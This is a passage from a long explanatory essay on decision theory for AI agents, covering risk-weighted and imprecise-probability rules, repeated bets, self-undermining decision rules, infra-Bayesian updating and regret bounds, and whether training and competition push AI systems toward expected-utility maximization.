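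If the agent's probability for toothpaste ranges from 10% to 80%, its probability for heads will range from 10% to 80% after a match and from 20% to 90% after a mismatch. The probability for heads becomes less precise whichever answer the agent gets, which statisticians call *dilation*. The ticket's lowest expected profit is −$30 after a match and −$20 after a mismatch, so a Gamma-maximin agent refuses it in both cases. If the agent foresees this, it will pay up to $10 not to hear the answer.

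The answer is still valuable under each probability function taken alone. If toothpaste is 10% likely, the agent should buy only after a mismatch, for an average profit of $25. If it is 80% likely, the agent should buy only after a match, for an average profit of $20. The best way to use the answer depends on the function, so neither plan is safe under all of them.

An agent that follows E-admissibility may either buy or refuse after hearing the answer. If it expects to decide by coin toss, listening is worth only $5 under every probability function in its set, so it should not listen. If it can count on itself to buy the ticket anyway, listening is harmless. Bradley and Steele examine such cases in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016). Here too, the agent can solve the problem by committing to a plan, without adopting a precise probability.

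### A hundred bets at once

An old argument for expected utility theory is that its followers do better in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such arguments lost some of their appeal as fewer theorists took utility to measure something real. Repeated gambles also raise a more specific problem for risk-weighted agents.

If an agent values money linearly and has r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble equals the average of the lower of two independent draws from it. This is because the chance that both draws reach a given amount is the square of the chance that one does, and these squares are the weights in Buchak's formula. For a bet with an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, the lower of two draws is $2 a quarter of the time and −$1 otherwise. The bet is therefore worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25, and the agent refuses it. But if the agent considers many such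 bets as a package, with a separate coin for each, it accepts them.

| Number of bets | Expected gain | REU of the package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| 2 | $1.00 | −$0.13 |
| 3 | $1.50 | $0.09 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $2.36 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $41.55 |
| 10,000 | $5,000.00 | $4,915.37 |

The agent accepts any package of three or more bets. With a hundred, the chance of losing money overall is less than one in two thousand.

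In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson wrote about a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer cannot consistently do this if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach along the way. After 99 bets, it would rather stop than take another, whatever had happened so far, so it prefers a package of 99 to a package of 100. By the same reasoning, it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to no bets at all. Each step relies on Independence, so the proof does not apply to the risk-weighted agent. That agent would refuse the hundredth bet on its own but prefers a package of 100 to a package of 99.

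This agent's behavior therefore depends on how it makes its choices. If it satisfies separability and foresees its later choices, it will reason backward from the last bet, refuse every one, and end up with nothing. If it chooses whole plans, it will take the hundred bets. Refusing them all isn't dominated, because accepting them all could lose $100. But the agent that refuses them would pay someone $41 to bind it to accept every bet, and that plan is dominated by accepting every bet without paying.

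In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), Johanna Thoma uses the effect of repetition to argue against Buchak's theory. Under common assumptions about dynamic choice, rational agents are guided by their attitudes to extended courses of action. Thoma argues that Buchak's theory then gives approximately the same advice as expected utility theory. If an agent may instead evaluate its choices one at a time or in small groups, its willingness to take a bet depends on how it groups them, and the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

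Other philosophers have defended risk aversion against long-run arguments. In *Is Risk Aversion Irrational?* (2020), H. Orri Stefánsson constructs what he considers the strongest argument that refusing a bet like Samuelson's is irrational, and finds that the argument depends on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion should doubt. In *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* (2023), Hayden Wilkinson also resists the conclusion that risk aversion has no place in practical choices.

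The arithmetic supports a limited version of Thoma's claim. The values in the table approach the expected gain because the bets are independent and equal in size. If one coin settled all hundred bets, the package would be a single chance of winning $200 or losing $100, worth −$25 to the agent. Many small bets also don't make a large one acceptable. Adding an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000 would lower the value of the hundred-bet package from $41.55 to about −$2,454. A risk-weighted agent that plans ahead will therefore treat routine, independent risks much as an expected-utility maximizer would, but still be cautious about rare, large or correlated ones.

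### Many copies of one agent

A person has to wait years for small risks to average out, but an AI system can run many copies at once, each facing its own bet. Whether each copy should accept its bet depends partly on what the copies want. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) contrasts copies that value one another's money as much as their own with copies that don't care about one another's money at all.

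Suppose a hundred copies of the agent with r(p) = p² are each offered the $2 bet on a separate coin. They all refuse if each cares only about its own winnings, but they all accept if each cares about the total and treats the shared decision as a choice of policy, because a policy of accepting is worth $41.55.

A copy that cares about the total but takes the others' choices as fixed might accept or refuse the bet, depending on what the others do. If no other copy accepts, the bet lowers the value of the total from $0 to −$0.25, so this copy refuses. But if even one other copy accepts, joining it raises the value from −$0.25 to −$0.13. It is therefore stable for all the copies to refuse and also for all of them to accept, and they need some way to reach the better outcome. Copies of the same program have an advantage, since each can expect the others to reason as it does.

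Agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the attitude that Forethought proposes to train into AI systems, do not change their minds in this way. They maximize expected utility with u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and a larger α means more caution. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the agent can value each independent bet separately and add the results. With α = 0.6 per dollar, the $2 bet is as good as losing about 10 cents for certain, and a hundred of them are as good as losing about $10. If the agent refuses one, it refuses any number of them, and a copy's choice does not depend on how many other copies accept. Samuelson's result applies fully here, because a CARA agent's wealth never affects which bets it accepts.

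This stability comes with extreme caution about larger sums. An agent with α = 0.6 would refuse an even chance of losing $1.16 or winning any amount, however large. It also refuses the package of a hundred bets, although the package is very unlikely to lose money. CARA agents escape Thoma's argument because they remain risk-averse however they group their bets. But they are expected-utility maximizers, so they don't support Buchak's theory.

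### Which rule an agent would choose for itself

Pettigrew thinks money-pump arguments give too much weight to special cases, because a rule that does badly in one sequence of choices might do well enough elsewhere to make up for it. Pettigrew's *Choosing from a point of view* (2025) gives the example of an agent with the risk function r(p) = p³ that thinks the tennis player Paolini has a 50% chance of winning her match. The agent can first take a bet that gains £2 if she wins and loses £1 if she loses. The next offer is equally likely to be the same bet again or the opposite bet, on her losing.

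The agent declines both bets. If the second bet is the opposite of the first, it misses out on a guaranteed £1, since taking both would gain £2 on one and lose £1 on the other. But when it is offered the first bet, it doesn't know what the second will be. If it took the first bet, and took the second only when that would guarantee £1, it would have a 25% chance of losing £1, a 50% chance of gaining £1 and a 25% chance of gaining £2. With r(p) = p³, this plan is worth −£0.14 to the agent, so it prefers to decline both.

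Pettigrew proposes a fairer test, which is to ask what rule an agent would choose if it used its own theory to compare rules. Early versions of this objection, such as the blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022), concentrate on Buchak's theory. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) extends it to the main rules for imprecise probabilities. The paper compares *picking strategies*, each of which specifies an option for every decision problem the agent might face. A strategy is worth whatever its chosen options yield. The basic version assumes that the agent assigns probabilities to the problems it might face, and that the problem it does face carries no information about the state of the world. It also assumes that the act of choosing a strategy does not lower the agent's utility or affect which problem comes up.

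A theory is *self-undermining* if, for some such probabilities, an agent that follows it must reject every strategy that always chooses as the theory recommends. Expected utility theory is never self-undermining. A strategy's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its expected utilities in the possible problems, so choosing the best option in each problem gives the best strategy.

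In one of Pettigrew's examples, an agent is offered a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins, and the price is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. If the agent thinks Paolini has a 50% chance of winning and has r(p) = p², it will pay up to £2.50 once it knows the price. Suppose that, before learning the price, the agent must appoint a proxy to decide whether to buy the bet.

| Most the proxy will pay | Expected gain | Value to the agent |
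|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0.00 | £0.00 |
| £2.50, the agent's own limit | £0.94 | −£0.17 |
| £5, the limit for an expected-utility maximizer | £1.25 | −£0.73 |

The agent would rather appoint a proxy who never buys than one who follows its own rule. Viewed in advance, its own rule gives only a one-in-eight chance of a win, and the agent gives such unlikely gains little weight. In this case, assessing its own rule makes the agent more cautious and moves it further from expected utility.

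In other cases the agent would choose a somewhat less cautious rule than its own. Pettigrew's 2023 draft considers problems with two options and two states, where one state has a 30% probability and each utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with r(p) = p² then prefers risk functions with an exponent between about 1.2 and 2 to its own, and an agent with an exponent of 1.5 prefers exponents between about 1.05 and 1.5. Neither agent prefers maximizing expected utility to its own rule. Pettigrew and colleagues find similar results for many other probabilities and exponents, but have no general theorem.

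Gamma-maximin is also self-undermining. Pettigrew and colleagues use Ellsberg's urn with £10 prizes and add £1 for taking the bet with unknown odds. An agent has a 50% chance of facing each of Ellsberg's two choices. If it follows gamma-maximin, it will take the bet with known odds in either case, which pays £5 on average whatever the color of the ball. Taking the other bet in either case pays £6 on average whatever the color, so the agent must prefer that strategy to its own.

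E-admissibility and maximality fare better. Pettigrew called them self-undermining too in a draft, but he withdraws the charge in its strong form in the final paper, because both rules permit an agent to maximize expected utility with one of the functions in its set. However, the agent usually may not use different functions for different problems. Suppose it might be offered a choice between £10 for certain and a bet that pays £20 if it rains, or a choice between the same £10 and a bet that pays £20 if it stays dry. Even if E-admissibility permits all four options, it still requires the agent to plan consistently. If the agent would take the £10 over the bet on rain, it should take the bet on dry weather over the £10, and it should not decide by tossing a separate coin for each problem.

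If the agent is certain that the problem it faces is independent of the weather, E-admissibility permits only strategies that maximize expected utility for a single probability function. Pettigrew and colleagues prove the same for maximality and Gamma-maximin, but they must also assume that the agent has precise probabilities for the problems it might face, spread widely enough that ties in expected utility have zero probability. The proof uses a version of Wald's theorem. Without this assumption, maximality can be much more lenient. In the Ellsberg example, it rules out no strategy if the agent thinks one of the two problems is only 10% likely.

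### Replies to the self-assessment argument

Pettigrew and colleagues argue that a self-undermining theory cannot be correct, because it can't be irrational to choose as the correct theory of rationality recommends. Such a theory also creates a dilemma for an agent that has learned which problem it faces. The agent must either do what the theory now recommends or do what it would have told a proxy to do.

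A theory can pass the test without being correct. A theory that permits every option passes. When the agent has no probabilities, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome also passes, because, as Pettigrew points out in a draft, every strategy has the same worst case if the agent might face a problem in which all options yield the lowest possible utility.

One reply is that decision theories were never meant for choosing among strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that the theories' defenders present them as applying to any choice with probabilities and utilities, and that a choice between proxies is such a choice. Another reply is to give up Bayes's rule and let an agent change its probabilities when it learns which problem it faces, so that its theory recommends what its best strategy requires. In the tennis example, an agent that heard the price was £1 would have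 to lower its probability of a win from 50% to below 32%, although the price is no evidence about Paolini. Pettigrew and colleagues consider this implication hard to accept.

Defenders of resolute choice can more naturally reply that an agent never faces the dilemma if it uses its theory only to choose a policy and then carries the policy out. But choosing a policy is harder for a risk-weighted agent, which generally can't settle one problem without considering the others. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that giving up the principle has practical disadvantages. As Buchak describes the argument, risk-weighted agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak denies that this makes such agents irrational.

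### How far these pressures reach

The need to assess one's own decision rule puts the most direct pressure on agents with imprecise probabilities. A capable AI will rarely know which decisions it will face, and if it chooses one strategy for all of them, it may have to act on a single probability function. An observer could then apply the same prior to its choices in different problems, which was impossible for the Gamma-maximin agent that planned for each problem separately. But the strongest results require the AI to have precise probabilities for which problems it will face, and an agent with too little evidence for precise beliefs about tennis or toothpaste may also lack those probabilities.

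A risk-weighted agent has less reason to become an expected-utility maximizer, because it can instead accept packages of small bets, commit to a plan before looking at evidence, or adopt a different risk function.

These pressures differ from a need to avoid exploitation. Neither the landowner who declines the survey nor the agent that refuses a hundred separate bets follows a dominated plan. Even the Gamma-maximin strategy that averages £5 instead of £6 isn't dominated, because it wins £10 rather than £1 if the agent is offered the choice between red and black and the ball is red. Bales's AVOIDANCE premise is about guaranteed losses, so it doesn't cover these cases. A supporter of the coherence argument could replace it with the claim that advanced AI will avoid low average returns, but a risk-weighted agent accepts a lower average in exchange for a better worst case.

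## Infra-Bayesianism, a worst-case theory from alignment research

Alignment researchers devised infra-Bayesianism for artificial agents, whereas the rival theories discussed so far came from philosophers and economists, who mostly wanted to judge or describe human choices. Diffractor (the online name of Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy presented it in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Filan (2022) interviewed her in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of possibilities, much as Gamma-maximin does, so it can violate Independence. But it updates its beliefs differently, which keeps it from abandoning its plans.

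### Why the truth may not be among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and a prior that gives each one a probability. The usual guarantees that it will learn to predict well assume that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers this assumption extremely unrealistic. The world is more complex than the agent, because the agent is part of it, and the agent can't compute with a hypothesis more complex than itself. The world may also contain a predictor that has a perfect model of the agent. The agent can't then have a perfect model of the predictor, since that would include a perfect model of itself.

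When all of an agent's hypotheses are false, its predictions may never improve. In one of Gelb's examples, an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. The coin actually lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After the first 15 tosses, the agent gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 65%, but the next 16 tosses all land heads. After every later run, it again favors the wrong side.

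An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the hypothesis that every second digit in a sequence is 0 consists of all probability distributions over sequences with that property. The agent can learn this pattern and benefit from it even if the process behind the other digits is too complex to model.

A commenter on Gelb's post objected that an agent can sometimes identify a hypothesis it can't compute. Suppose an unknown function reports the size of either the largest group of mutual friends in a network or the largest group of mutual strangers. Both are hard to compute for big networks, but the agent can tell which one the function reports by testing it on a network where everyone is friends. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no practical list of hypotheses will include an exact description of the universe.

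Gelb also describes a predictor, Omega, that makes money from an agent's false model. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. Omega can predict both the correct answers and the agent's answers, and it chooses which question to ask. The agent can decline to answer. If it answers, it wins $1.10 if it is right and loses $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian agent that assumes Omega's choice doesn't depend on the agent's answers expects to gain at least 5 cents on average, so it answers. But Omega asks a question the agent would get wrong whenever there is one, so the agent wins only if it would get both right, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

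An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers it plans to give, one of these ways would lose it money on average, so it declines. Gelb calls the Bayesian agent's loss a Dutch book, but it isn't strictly a money pump. Omega wins because it knows more, and a Bayesian agent that thought Omega was probably predicting its answers would also decline. If Omega actually chose at random, the infra-Bayesian agent would miss an average gain of 5 cents. It could secure that gain by answering at random, if Omega couldn't predict its coin. Diffractor and Kosoy don't let their agents randomize, partly because something in the environment might be able to read the coin.

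### Affine measures and two kinds of mixture

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version of the mathematics for problems with finitely many outcomes. An *affine measure* consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ that multiplies it, and an offset b. Neither λ nor b is negative. If f is the agent's utility for each history, the affine measure a gives it the value

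a(f) = λ E_μ[f] + b.

An *infradistribution* Ψ is a set of affine measures, and its *lower expectation* is the lowest value that any of them gives:

E_Ψ[f] = min over a in Ψ of a(f).

The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this rule is Gamma-maximin. If the set also contains only one affine measure, the agent maximizes expected utility.

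The agent can combine infradistributions in two ways. In a weighted mixture, each infradistribution has a prior weight, and a policy is worth the weighted average of its lower expectations. A Knightian mixture pools the sets without weights, so a policy is worth the lowest of its lower expectations. If one hypothesis describes an ordinary world and another allows almost any disaster, the second will usually determine a policy's value in a Knightian mixture, whereas a weighted mixture also takes the first into account.

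| Policy | Ordinary world | Disaster | Weighted mixture, 95% to 5% | Knightian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.80 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The agent acts boldly with the weighted mixture, but with the Knightian mixture it sacrifices a good life in the ordinary world to make the disaster very slightly better.

### Updating at the urn

The earlier example used Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A yellow ball paid $100. If the ball was not yellow, the agent chose between a bet that paid $100 on red and one that paid $100 on black. The Gamma-maximin agent, which updated by Bayes's rule, planned to bet on black but switched to red after learning that the ball was not yellow.

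An infra-Bayesian agent updates by a different rule. When it learns that an event L has occurred, it changes each affine measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μL is the part of μ that covers histories in which L occurs, and 1 − L picks out the histories that the news has ruled out. The function g is the utility those histories would have given the agent. The agent adds the expected value of g over those histories to the offset instead of discarding it. It then shifts and rescales all the values together so that a constant utility of 0 is worth 0 and a constant utility of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't affect its choice, and in the urn example it leaves the values unchanged.

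Before the draw, each possible number of black balls has one affine measure, with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After the news "not yellow", three of them look like this.

| Black balls in the urn | Remaining probability | Offset | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | $66.67 | $100.00 | $66.67 |
| 30 | 2/3 | $33.33 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| 60 | 1 | $0 | $33.33 | $66.67 |

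If the urn holds 30 black balls, for example, there was a 1/3 chance of yellow, so the offset is 1/3 × $100. A bet on red or black adds another 1/3 × $100. The lowest total across all possible urns is $33.33 for red and $66.67 for black, so the agent sticks with black and has no reason to pay anyone to hold it to that choice.

The same reasoning applies to any infradistribution. The update moves value from one term of the formula to the other, so each plan has the same value before and after the news, and the best plan stays best. The agent is therefore dynamically consistent whatever order the news arrives in, whereas rectangular beliefs achieve this only for a particular order.

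### Depending on what did not happen

The agent gives up separability to get this consistency. Suppose a yellow ball would have paid nothing. Then the offsets are all $0, and after learning "not yellow" the agent chooses red, although its evidence and its two options are the same as before. It chooses black only if a yellow ball would have paid more than $50.

The agent's choice can even depend on what it would have done if events had gone differently. In an example from Diffractor and Kosoy, the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

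Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, it has no reason to favor either word, since each could earn it 1 or 0. But if it would have said "tails" after tails, the offsets are 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, so saying "tails" now is worth at least 0.5 and saying "heads" only 0.25. If it would have said "heads" after tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25, and the ranking reverses, with "heads" worth 0.25 and "tails" worth 0.

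Gustafsson would call this irrational, as he does when Machina's agent gives weight to outcomes that can no longer happen. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism answer that Bayes's rule also ties an agent to a prior it might now question. They add that learning guarantees are stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm meant to achieve them should stay consistent with it. That is a good reason for a designer to use the infra-Bayesian update rule, but it doesn't show that an agent without the rule would be irrational.

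### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Diffractor and Kosoy represent a perfect predictor by a set of environments, one for each possible prediction. They give an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, to an agent whose action contradicts the prediction. Because the agent judges each action by its worst case, it disregards environments where the prediction is false. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

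Critics complained that this builds the desired answer into the setup, since it adds an impossible outcome only for the agent to ignore it. Kosoy has since found formulations that don't need the infinite reward. A December 2025 post by Gelb, listed on LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, formalizes such problems with a "fuzzy" version of the theory.

### Guarantees about learning

A learning agent's *regret* is the difference between the reward it could have had, by some standard, and the reward it gets. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Each arm has a fixed but unknown set of probability distributions over results, and in each round an imaginary adversary picks one distribution from the set. If the best arm guarantees an expected reward of v, the regret over N rounds is

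N × v − (expected total reward),

for the adversary that makes this figure largest. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy's algorithm keeps regret to about √N, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore halves, roughly, each time the number of rounds quadruples.

In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The algorithm can learn the total while preparing for any split. In exchange, its regret is measured against the best guaranteed reward, a lower standard than the best fixed choice in hindsight, which work on adversarial bandits usually uses.

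*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, Conference on Learning Theory, 2025) extends the theory to tasks with several steps. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the paper's bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes T, while an earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000. The paper also determines which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows more slowly than T raised to some power below 1. Its algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could match its square-root growth.

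### The first working agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with few outcomes and no lasting state, so one choice does not change the situation for the next. Because the update rule is linear, the program only has to store the corner points of an infradistribution. As a check, they gave the agent a single affine measure, and its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's in four environments.

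They then tested it on two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step, within 30–70% for the first arm and 40–80% for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret was at most 0.3 per step, when the first arm would have averaged 0.7. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. One that favored the first arm could average 0.3 when the second would have averaged 0.8, a regret of 0.5 per step. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over both ranges would also choose the second arm, so the test shows an advantage only over badly chosen priors.

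In another test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with a 70% chance and the other with a 30% chance, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but used a Knightian mixture for whether the world was risky.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
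|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gave it about a hundred times the median regret. A Bayesian agent probably would not need a very accurate prior. Each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world loses 9.6 on average, and avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses 0.4. So an expected-utility maximizer that knew which arm paid more often would avoid that arm if it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4%. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%.

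Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. Taking only the opaque box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent made the best choice at every accuracy they tried. However, it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no ambiguity to guard against. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and accounted for how the predictor would respond to them, which an expected-utility maximizer could also do.

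### Pessimism, the choice of set and computation

One objection to infra-Bayesianism is that an agent that prepares for the worst could do nothing else. A person could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but shouldn't plan the day around it. Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. It still has a weighted prior over hypotheses, and a hypothesis can limit the chance of a stroke. A hypothesis under which every policy ends in the same disaster doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses, because in a weighted mixture it changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

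Several hypotheses can also be true at once. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on all of them will earn at least about as much as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. An agent in a harmless world can therefore do well if one of its hypotheses captures what makes the world harmless.

A stranger worry is that an agent might destroy resources to keep a hypothetical enemy from using them. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, an unknown force could do more damage if more energy were available. With a weighted mixture, the agent burns energy only if the protection gained under that hypothesis, multiplied by its weight, exceeds the energy's value under the ordinary hypothesis, multiplied by that hypothesis's weight. A Knightian mixture has no weights, so this limit doesn't apply.

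Much therefore depends on which uncertainties the designer leaves unweighted, and critics ask what facts could make one set of distributions the right one. One answer is to treat the set as the condition for a guarantee. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation, and if it isn't, there is no guarantee. A larger set is more likely to include the true distribution but guarantees less. The theory uses the worst case because reasoning from the best case gives no such guarantee. Designers still have to decide which guarantee they want and include a true hypothesis, but infra-Bayesianism makes including one easier because a hypothesis can be true without being complete.

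The computational objection is harder to answer. An infra-Bayesian agent, like a Bayesian one, cannot compute a prior broad enough for the real world, and it must also track the reward it would have received in histories that did not occur. Aryal and colleagues avoided these difficulties by using small problems, and extending the method to large or continuous ones remains an open problem. Kosoy suspects that an agent that can always get from any state to any other would do almost as well with a simpler rule that remembers only the current state.

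## Whether training and competition turn AI systems into expected-utility maximizers

Designers can build agents that don't maximize expected utility, as the infra-Bayesian program shows. According to the coherence argument, such agents will not last, because developers, competitors or the agents themselves will remove any disposition that others could exploit. Bales calls this prediction AVOIDANCE.

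### Pressure to become unexploitable

Bales describes several sources of pressure. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, and they keep the most capable systems and abandon the rest. AI systems are also likely to help train their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all this work should make exploitation rarer. *Revealed Rationality* cites some evidence of this effect. When researchers rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, its forecasts also became harder to bet against, although nobody had trained it to be consistent.

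Bales accepts that the pressure exists but doubts that it will remove every exploitable disposition. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. On a board of three, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has the same kind of preferences as the job candidate in the dean's office. Companies presumably keep majority voting because the cycles do them little harm or because voting has other advantages.

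To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, someone has to know about them, want to use them, and own something the agent will trade for. Such a person could often take the agent's money more easily by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market. Expected-utility maximizers are vulnerable to these methods too, so a developer with limited resources might protect an AI better by teaching it about finance than by removing the last inconsistencies from its preferences.

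AI systems may be easier to exploit than people. Bales notes that an adversary might get access to a system's source code. An adversary could also put thousands of questions to a public model, find a sequence of offers that costs it a dollar, and use the sequence against every copy. But the developer could then correct every copy at once, perhaps by blocking that sequence without changing how the model evaluates gambles.

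An AI that trains its own successor has another reason not to change its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without the cycle might prefer A to C and pay to exchange C for A, which the first AI would see as paying for something worse. Similarly, a risk-weighted AI would not want a successor that takes the mixed lottery over a sure million. It would do better to build one that has the same risk function and sticks to its plans.

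Bales therefore defends a weaker premise, that AI systems will be pushed toward maximizing expected utility mainly in situations that they encounter often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

Reinforcement learning also pushes AI systems toward maximizing expected utility, even when no one is exploiting them, because it strengthens behavior that earns a higher average reward. A risk-weighted agent that refuses every bet with an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1 earns nothing, while accepting earns 50 cents per bet on average. If the reward is money, the agent will learn to accept. This threatens risk-weighted agents more directly than money pumps do, but it affects only the kinds of choices included in training. An agent that has learned to accept thousands of small bets might still be cautious about a rare, large one.

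### Why exact maximization is too hard

Suppose an agent can fund any combination of 50 projects that fits its budget, and each project's value depends on which others it funds. There are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. If the results also depend on 100 unknown yes-or-no facts, there are about 10³⁰ possible states of the world. Some problems of this size are easy. For example, if all the projects cost the same and their values add up, the agent can fund them in order of value. But no known method solves the general problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of projects.

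Bales reports an argument by Bossaerts, van Rooij and their colleagues that this difficulty also applies to agents that merely behave as if they maximized expected utility. Such an agent's choices would still be solutions to the intractable problem, however it arrived at them, so we should not expect any machine to choose this way in every case.

Bales replies that an AI could describe the world more coarsely, use a method that comes close to the best answer, or maximize expected utility only in a limited range of situations. These approximations differ, and some leave large mistakes. Suppose an agent with a budget of $10 million always funds the affordable project with the most value per dollar. One project costs $6 million and has a value of 9, and two others cost $5 million each and have a value of 7 each. The agent funds the first and can't afford another, so it gets 9 when it could have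 had 14. If the first project had not been available, it would have funded the other two. The agent follows a dominated plan even though nobody has exploited it and it faces no uncertainty.

An agent that follows a rival theory can also come close to maximizing expected utility. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p^1.1 values an even chance of $100 at about $46.65, while an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities values it at $50. Anyone who predicts that AI will approximately maximize expected utility has to specify how closely, and in which choices, to rule out an agent like this one.

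### What markets and evolution select

Competition could protect agents with unusual preferences. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved that no consumer in a competitive economy makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. The consumers in their model may mispredict their own future behavior, and their preferences can take almost any time-separable form. Time-separable means roughly that the value of a stream of consumption is the sum of its values in separate periods. A monopolist could exploit some of these consumers, but competition prevents this. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) also say that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for agents who mispredict their own behavior.

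The risk-weighted agent in the ticket sequence shows how this protection might work. It would pay up to $9,900 for a guarantee that it will refuse the exchange. A single seller could charge nearly that much, but if many firms could offer the guarantee, competition would push the price down toward the cost of providing it. The agent would then lose little money because of its preferences and have little reason to change them.

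This extends the theorem by analogy, since Laibson and Yariv studied people who change their minds, not attitudes to risk. Many AI systems will also trade in settings with little competition. An AI might deal with only one platform, or with the only attacker who has found its weakness.

Evolutionary models are used to study which preferences spread. In von Widekind (2005), *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, agents meet at random in pairs and play a game. Each agent chooses by its own preferences, but how well those preferences spread depends on the game's payoffs. The agents can see each other's preferences, and they always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent would prefer to change its strategy alone.

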